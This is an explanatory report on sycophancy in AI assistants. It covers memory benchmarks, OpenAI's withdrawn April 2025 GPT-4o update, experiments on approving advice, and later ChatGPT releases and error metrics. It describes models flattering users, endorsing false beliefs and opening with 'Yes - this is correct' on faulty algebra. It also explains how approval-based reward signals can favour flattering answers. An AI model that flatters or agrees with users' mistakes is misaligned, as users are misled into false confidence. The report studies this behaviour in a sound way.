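Memory can lead an assistant to agree with a user's mistakes, and it may also lead the assistant to bring up personal details that have nothing to do with the question. Pulipaka and colleagues call the second problem cross-domain leakage, and *PersistBench* tests for it alongside sycophancy. Each test gives a model a question and between 4 and 16 memories. In one example of a bad response, an assistant recommends mounted animals for a lodge because the user believes that taxidermy is honourable.

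The median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the leakage tests and 59% of the sycophancy tests, while three models failed every sycophancy test.

These rates are much higher than users should expect in practice. Each model answered every question three times and failed the question if any answer was bad. When only one answer per question is counted, the median rates are 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. The test cases also came from a search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and only those that also made other models fail were kept.

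Even so, the memories clearly had an effect. In a smaller test, replacing them with memories from unrelated cases cut the sycophancy failure rate from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy tests on average. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because the model that judged the answers could see the memories and might have counted answers that matched them by coincidence as sycophantic.

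*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for irrelevant personal details, sycophancy and repetition in assistants' answers. Repetition here means giving similar answers to different questions because the assistant keeps returning to the same memories. The paper divides sycophancy into agreeing with false facts, taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas, and confirming memories that do not exist. In the last case, a user might refer to something they never told the assistant, and the assistant might pretend to remember it.

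Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61% relative to their scores without memory. More than half of the 1,700 questions test repetition and only 100 test agreement with false facts, so the overall score is a poor measure of factual errors. On those 100 questions, two older models scored much lower with memory. GPT-4o-mini fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62.

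Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems often retrieved notes even when none were relevant, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention here measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its prompt while writing. The extra attention to the notes fits the pattern of errors, but it does not prove that the notes caused a particular answer.

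### The case for memory

An assistant without memory has to ask for information again or make assumptions. For example, it may suggest a beef recipe to someone who said last week that they were vegetarian. A stored note about their diet would prevent this mistake, and the assistant should defer to the user in this case.

*PersistBench* includes 100 questions for which memory is useful. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use all the relevant memories in 2% of these questions, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also had one of the lowest leakage rates, at 13%, but this may partly be because it ignored memories.

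Memory can make factual answers more accurate when the user is right. In MIST, correct beliefs stored in memory led GPT-5.2 to fix 38% to 43% of the science answers it had first got wrong, with Mem0 at the lower end of this range. GPT-5.2 answered about 88% of the science questions correctly without context. In every 100 questions, Mem0 would therefore add about 4.6 right answers if the user's beliefs were all correct and lose about 3.6 if they were all mistaken. On these figures, Mem0 would improve accuracy if more than about 44% of the relevant beliefs were correct.

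This is a rough estimate, because it ignores right answers that changed to some other wrong option. It also compares memory with no context at all. Using the full conversation fixed 40% of wrong answers, about as many as Mem0, and caused less sycophancy. Better notes might therefore keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

Filtering out memories is a less promising solution. Pulipaka and colleagues tried including only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest filter reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but models then failed 97% of the tests that required memory. Having another model choose the memories reduced leakage but hardly changed sycophancy. A stored misconception about smoking and diet is relevant to a question about smoking and diet, so a relevance filter would tend to keep it.

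Instructions can help some models use memories more carefully. The best instruction Pulipaka and colleagues tested was to use relevant memories but never treat a user's beliefs as facts. It worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) instead adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers. This substantially improved factual accuracy without making the answers less personal.

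An accurate memory can also cause harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers could lead an assistant to omit safety information from later answers to unrelated questions. Someone who once asked for a brief email might still want a full explanation of a drug's risks.

### Why these errors may be hard to notice

People often look for a mistake when an answer surprises them. In *The Decision to Verify*, for example, some participants said they checked answers that sounded wrong. An answer that repeats what the user already believes is unlikely to sound wrong, so the user may have no reason to check it. Errors that match the user's beliefs therefore seem more plausible than other errors. In signal detection terms, this would lower the user's sensitivity, even if the user was no more willing to accept answers in general.

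An assistant's agreement can also look like independent confirmation when it is not. Suppose a user is 70% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and an assistant without memory is right 90% of the time. If the assistant agrees, the user can reasonably be about 95% sure. Now suppose memory makes the assistant replace 41% of its right answers with the user's mistake, as happened to GPT-5.2 with Mem0 on the moral questions. If it agrees, the user should then be at most about 83% sure. At the 4% rate for science questions, the figure would be about 94%, almost the same as without memory.

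These are reasons to expect people to miss such errors more often, but not evidence that they do. *The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan and colleagues, offers some indirect support, although its chatbot had no memory. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to choose the right answer, and the odds fell by about 31% for each standard deviation increase in trust. People who were more familiar with the topic also did worse. Some of them may have shared the chatbot's misconception, but the study did not measure what they believed before they saw its answer.

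The usual measure of overreliance is how many people abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's advice. This could entirely miss the harm done when an assistant repeats a user's mistake, because the user had no right answer to abandon and may not change their answer at all. The harm is that they become more confident in the mistake or lose a chance to be corrected.

Experiments on whether people catch the errors of an assistant with a real memory feature are hard to find. Studies of people using assistants with memory tend to measure other things. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, people whose chatbot had memory tended to feel better understood but rated its recommendations about the same. *What should AI forget?* (2026) measured whether people trusted a system to manage its memory as described, which is different from trusting its answers.

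The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to testing how an assistant's memory affects whether users accept its mistakes, because one of its chatbots used summaries of earlier conversations. The experiment found no detectable effect of this memory on how many impossible suggestions people accepted, but it did not test what happens when an assistant repeats a mistake the user already believes. MIST, *PersistBench* and *OP-Bench* do test such mistakes, but they measure only the model's answers, not how users respond to them.

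Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots should show which remembered details they used in each answer, and ChatGPT now displays memory sources. For the question about smoking and vegetarians, such a display could show that the answer rested on the user's own opinion, but this would help only if the user looked at it and realised that the opinion might be wrong.

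## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and within days began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Two company posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explain what happened. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide to release it.

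### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April list improvements to memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

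On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. That spring and summer, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. Individual cases like this can't show how often users believed such claims.

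### How ratings can reward agreement

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Users can give an error a thumbs-down only if they notice it. If a more agreeable style led users to accept more wrong answers, the model could therefore get more approval without becoming more accurate.

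The weight given to user ratings also matters. In an invented example, the model can either point out the weaknesses of the cereal café or praise the idea. The candid answer scores 0.9 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Total for candid answer | Total for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
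| 35% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer when ratings make up less than 40% of the total, and the flattering answer when they make up more. Several small changes could therefore each look harmless but together make training favour the flattering answer.

OpenAI's early assessment was that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher training data had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the user feedback contributed.

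OpenAI also said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Later experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal profiles made many models more sycophantic, though neither team tested the April update.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI found |
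|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | No result |

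The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of approval. If people gave flattering answers a thumbs-up in the training data, they would probably favour them in the trial too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers saw the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

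OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. But testers' impressions can also be wrong, and a company could hardly cancel every update that felt slightly off to someone. A sycophancy test could have shown whether the testers were right, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

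People in the trial liked a model that the public complained about within hours. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may, for example, enjoy a compliment at first but get irritated when the compliments continue. The people who complained publicly may also have differed from the average user.

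OpenAI didn't say in its posts whether the update gave more wrong answers or made people more likely to believe them. Good results in maths and coding give only limited reassurance, because the warm models in the Oxford study kept similar scores on knowledge and maths tests while making more mistakes in conversation.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update. Users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

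The clearest evidence of change is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 69% fall could mean from 10% of responses to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

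OpenAI also widened its testing to cover related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a test of emotional reliance on the chatbot, and its *GPT-5.3 Instant* system card (March 2026) gave three models' scores on a test of this kind.

The company has been less consistent about publishing limitations. In its release notes for a voice update in June 2025, it warned of unexpected variations in tone and pitch. It listed no limitations in the notes for changes to ChatGPT's conversational tone in January and February 2026, although the problem in April 2025 had been tone.

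OpenAI withdrew another update in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, when automated monitoring detected more flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of responses from a model called o4-mini. The withdrawal suggests that the company was watching for problems after release, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had become better at catching sycophancy beforehand.

### Why people rate agreement highly

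In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people give better ratings to an AI that takes their side. They first measured how often 11 models approved of things users had done or planned to do. The 11 included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All were available by August 2025, and the GPT-4o version predated the April update.

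The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. One Reddit user had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. Another person replied that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

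Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, so the relative difference would be larger than 49%. When replies to the advice requests clearly approved or disapproved, 39% of the human ones approved, compared with an average of 87% for the models.

Most replies did neither. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the counts in an earlier version of the study, which had the same title. The table includes every classified reply to the advice requests.

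| Source of reply | Openly approved | Openly disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did, but the larger difference was how rarely they told anyone they were wrong. The human replies came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend's advice.

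The table also qualifies OpenAI's claims about GPT-5. GPT-5 approved of people seeking advice more often than GPT-4o did, and disapproved only slightly more often. It did better on the statements about potentially harmful actions, openly approving in 4% of its replies, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. OpenAI measured sycophancy differently, so its figures could be right even though GPT-5 still seldom criticised people who asked for advice.

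The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom the community had blamed. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict. Because the sample included no posters who were in the right, this part of the study can't show whether the models were lenient with everyone or poor at telling who was at fault.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be the poster's fault. In one such conflict, a couple announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded friendly or machine-like, and the second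 varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI.

In the third experiment, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable, and to remain polite and empathetic in both cases.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the reply approved. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

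| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
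| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends, yet they had a higher opinion of the adviser that gave it. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest difference, but a company comparing average ratings from thousands of users would easily detect it and might mistake it for an improvement. Participants saw only one kind of reply, much as ChatGPT users usually do before pressing thumbs-up. They showed little sign of noticing the bias, since 7% of those whose AI took their side described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those whose AI did not.

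Friendly wording had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but it did affect trust. In the first experiment, approving replies raised moral trust when they sounded machine-like but hardly at all when they sounded friendly. This resembles Sun and Wang's results with complimentary and neutral chatbots. If obvious flattery is easier to notice than quiet agreement, that could help explain why users protested against the April update within days while the March version stayed in use.

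The experiments had no neutral adviser, so the difference between the groups could come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that a true midpoint is hard to find because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that received no reply would have helped separate the two effects.

Personal advice also lacks the clear right answers of a quiz. The researchers could use the Reddit verdict as a standard for the imagined conflicts, although it reflects the norms of one online community. They deliberately chose ambiguous situations for the real conflicts, and the AI was given only one side. Someone who became less willing to apologise may have been misled, or may have had little to apologise for. The researchers instructed the disapproving AI to blame participants whatever they had done, so moving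 towards its view was not necessarily an improvement. These results are strong evidence that an AI's approval influences people, but they don't measure how often people accept wrong answers.

The conversations were also short. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone talks to a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

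### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people like a warm assistant, and developers have good reason to care whether their products are pleasant to use. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

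These users may have missed GPT-4o's friendliness, its readiness to agree, or both. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant can sound friendly without making people more convinced that they are right. A developer could therefore try to keep the friendly tone and still have the model tell users when they are wrong.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures on which the April update had done well.

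In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a more conversational tone. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* lists its new style presets as "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky", which joined earlier ones such as "Cynic" and "Robot". The presets largely fulfilled OpenAI's promise to let users choose a personality. People who dislike warmth can avoid it, but those who choose a friendly style may not know whether it affects how critically they read the answers.

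OpenAI kept changing the default tone. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the situation. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone" and more likely to put the most important information first.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* said that feedback about GPT-4o's style and warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weak evidence that few people preferred GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and free users could not select it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people.

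## The shorter, more personalised ChatGPT of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (OpenAI, 2026), describes shorter answers, fewer factual errors and more use of the information ChatGPT has about the user. Shorter answers and greater personalisation could change how critically people read an answer, while fewer errors would help even if people read as before.

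### Shorter answers and more personal ones

OpenAI had already been trimming ChatGPT's answers. According to its release notes, an update on 3 March reduced unnecessary caveats, and one on 16 March cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…". GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to be more concise while keeping its warmth, with fewer follow-up questions and "gratuitous emojis". OpenAI promised that another update, on 28 May, would mean fewer answers that were too long or full of bullet points, so the first version evidently still produced too many of them.

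On health questions, GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than the model it replaced. The table shows average answer lengths, in characters, on four versions of HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and, for the model that followed in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
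|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2,145 | 1,724 | 1,922 | 1,514 |
| HealthBench Hard | 2,022 | 1,693 | 1,794 | 1,450 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 2,186 | 1,717 | 1,919 | 1,511 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2,872 | 2,285 | 2,775 | 2,894 |

GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 6% to 21% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's but shorter than GPT-5.2 Instant's. They may well have been shorter than GPT-5.3 Instant's on everyday questions, but OpenAI didn't publish an average length for those answers.

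The new model also makes more use of past chats, files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. In OpenAI's example, someone in San Francisco asks which new tea place to try. GPT-5.3 Instant lists seven shops, while GPT-5.5 Instant mentions that the user often goes to Asha Tea House and prefers Taiwanese teas to sugary boba, then recommends four places that suit those tastes.

Here the personal information changes the recommendations themselves, whereas the assistant in the flood-budget experiment gave everyone the same arguments and changed only the framing. Users want personalised recommendations when they ask about taste, but the reply also contains factual claims, such as that one shop serves less-sweet drinks. A user who sees their own habits described accurately might trust the claims about the shops more than they should. No experiment seems to have tested this.

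### How OpenAI counted the errors

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

"Fewer claims" could mean a smaller number of wrong claims or a smaller share. Suppose the old model makes 20 claims in an answer and gets two wrong, while the new one makes 10 and gets one wrong. The number of wrong claims has halved, but each claim is as likely to be wrong as before.

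According to the system card, a language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors, and OpenAI calculated both the percentage of claims that were wrong and the percentage of answers with at least one error. The published reductions are therefore probably in the share of wrong claims, which wouldn't fall just because the answers got shorter. Brevity is also unlikely to explain the medical part of the reductions, since the new model's answers to health questions were longer.

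The percentage of false claims can mislead in other ways. If a model cuts ten correct but unnecessary claims from a 20-claim answer with two errors, the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, although the reader sees no more errors than before. Adding true but trivial claims lowers the rate. A wrong drug dose also counts the same as a wrong publication date. OpenAI doesn't say how often the model that checked the claims was wrong.

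OpenAI chose the questions because models were likely to get them wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Users had already noticed an error in the flagged conversations, so the 37.3% fall there is weak evidence about mistakes that nobody spotted.

### A correction below the first line

One of OpenAI's examples shows why it matters how much of an answer people read. A user uploads some algebra that solves √(x + 7) = x − 1 and concludes that x = 3, then asks whether it looks okay. The solution is wrong because, when x = 3, the left side is √10, or about 3.16, and the right side is 2.

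GPT-5.5 Instant begins, "Yes - this is correct." It praises the steps and suggests one "tiny improvement" in the wording. It identifies the mistake only after substituting 3 into the equation, and then finds the faulty step. Squaring both sides gives x + 7 = x² − 2x + 1, which rearranges to x² − 3x − 6 = 0, but the user had written x² − x − 6 = 0. The right answer is (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37.

GPT-5.3 Instant's answer also begins by approving the work and later shows that 3 fails. But it describes the algebra as fine and concludes that the equation has no real solution. OpenAI calls the new answer stronger because it recovers from its initial mistake, and it clearly is stronger for someone who reads to the end. But a student who reads only the first line of either answer will wrongly believe that the work is correct.

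The first line is also the worst place for this mistake because the user had asked a yes-or-no question, and a yes that matched what they already thought gave them little reason to keep reading.

The model probably began with a verdict because it had not yet done the check. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 Instant at a low reasoning effort, so the model may do much of its working in the text that users see. Shortening such an answer could remove the correction and leave the error.

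### Could users still accept more errors?

The number of errors that users accept depends on both the model and the reader:

accepted errors = error rate × false acceptance rate

If the error rate falls by 52.5%, the new rate is 47.5% of the old one. Users would have to accept wrong claims about 2.1 times as often (1/0.475) to cancel the improvement. That is impossible if they already accepted more than 47.5% of wrong claims, because they cannot accept more than 100%. If the error rate falls by 37.3%, they would have to accept wrong claims about 1.6 times as often, which is impossible if they already accepted more than 62.7%.

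The table gives the break-even points for four kinds of user. For comparison, the last column shows what would happen if the odds of accepting a wrong answer doubled, roughly the effect Yazan and colleagues found for a warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify*.

| Wrong claims accepted before | Rate that would cancel a 52.5% fall in errors | Rate that would cancel a 37.3% fall | Rate if the odds doubled |
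|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| 40% | 84% | 64% | 57% |
| 60% | Impossible | 96% | 75% |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible | 89% |

Even an effect of that size would cancel only the smaller improvement, and only for the most careful users. There is also no particular reason to expect such an effect, since OpenAI says it kept ChatGPT's warmth rather than adding more. On these figures, the update probably reduced the number of errors people accepted.

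A good track record could have a larger effect than tone. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, seeing an adviser be right four times in a row raised the share of people who followed its wrong advice from 38% to 67%. An increase that large would cancel out a 37.3% fall in errors, but not a 52.5% fall. ChatGPT's users seldom find out so clearly whether an answer was right, so their trust would probably grow more slowly.

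All of this is only an illustration, because OpenAI's reductions come from specially chosen questions and nobody has published false acceptance rates for either model. The formula also leaves out how serious the errors are, how many questions people ask and how many right answers they reject. If people bring ChatGPT more medical questions because it has become more reliable, they may accept more medical errors in total even though each answer is safer.

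The false acceptance rate can also rise even if the reader's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the old model makes ten errors, five obvious and five subtle, and a reader accepts one of the obvious errors and four of the subtle ones. If the new model makes only the subtle errors, the reader still accepts four. Total errors have fallen by half, but accepted errors have fallen by only a fifth. Whether this happened with GPT-5.5 Instant depends on which errors OpenAI removed, which the published percentages don't show.

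### What memory sources show

Along with the new model, OpenAI introduced memory sources for all ChatGPT models. This feature shows users which saved memories or past chats ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and lets them delete or correct anything outdated. OpenAI warns that it may not show everything that shaped the answer. For instance, it may list a few of the most relevant past chats and leave out others that ChatGPT searched and used.

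Memory sources show why an answer is personal, not whether its claims are true. For the tea recommendations, the sources might include an old chat about Asha Tea House, but that chat isn't evidence of what the other shops sell. A user who mistakes memory sources for ordinary references could think the answer is better supported than it is.

The sources are more useful when the error comes from the memory itself. If ChatGPT recommends a restaurant near an address the user has left, the user would see the old address in the source and could correct it for next time. Users would find it harder to spot an error when the memory records a misconception they still hold.

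Users may also not check the memory sources. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, even though the sources bore directly on whether the answer was right. Because the display can be incomplete, a user who checks it and finds nothing suspicious still can't be sure that an old conversation didn't influence the answer. If the user shares the chat, the recipient doesn't see the memory sources.

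Users can check more directly by asking the same question in a temporary chat, which doesn't use memory, and comparing the answers. A model's answers vary somewhat between attempts, so a small difference means little, but a changed conclusion would be a good reason to look further.

### No published test of user reliance

OpenAI appears not to have published any test of whether people accept more or fewer wrong answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than from its predecessor. The system card covers hallucinations, health, bias, jailbreaks and several kinds of harmful content. Its "emotional reliance" test concerns unhealthy attachment to the chatbot and scores the model's replies to simulated users. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.995 (higher is better), but the difference was not statistically significant.

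The card also has no sycophancy score, although OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process after withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025. The company may have run them without publishing the results. It monitored trials with real users before the release and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, but this again measured what the model wrote rather than what users believed.

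The way OpenAI released the update would have allowed some comparisons. Plus and Pro subscribers began getting the enhanced personalisation in May, and users of the free version and the cheaper Go plan from 9 June. Free users' answers also draw on fewer past chats. OpenAI could have given some free users the new personalisation at random, asked them questions with known answers and compared their decisions with everyone else's.

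### The August update and the current model

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the default for Free and Go users. Subscribers also got a slider to control how much the model thinks before answering, and free users got a "Think" button for harder questions.

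OpenAI meant the new models to give more focused answers and to offer a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". In its example, a user asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answers in about 175 words and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 70. Both say the rider should stay dry and mention the headwind, but only the longer answer warns of dangerous surf and rip currents. The user asked only about getting wet on the ride, so leaving out the warning is reasonable. It would matter to someone who planned to swim, though, and counting false statements doesn't capture omissions like this.

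OpenAI reported that, on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. These percentages can't be combined with the 52.5% from May, which counted claims instead of whole answers.

Measuring the share of answers that contain an error favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 33% of 20-claim answers contain an error, compared with 18% of 10-claim answers. Halving the length would therefore cut that share by 45% without making any claim more reliable.

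GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were 19% to 21% shorter on three of the four health tests. If the number of claims fell in proportion, the shorter length could explain at most about a one-fifth reduction in answers with errors, far less than 68%. According to the system card, Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of questions. Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes set but by only about 30% on the other two, so the figure in the announcement reflects Luna's best result.

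The health scores are also evidence that shorter answers needn't be worse. Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on all four tests, even before OpenAI adjusted the scores to stop longer answers from gaining an advantage.

In late November 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's Chat tab to a version of GPT-6.2 Sol. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) describes it as optimised for everyday conversations. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) lists improvements in understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web.

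### How often models guess

A model that doesn't know something can say so or guess. If it says so, the reader has no error to detect. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual recall to measure which of the two a model does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026, the company removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

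The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of guesses among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

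A high rate matters less when a model answers more questions correctly, because it has fewer left to guess at. The next table estimates each model's results on 100 questions. Some entries for the two Claude models are calculated from the company's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
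|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
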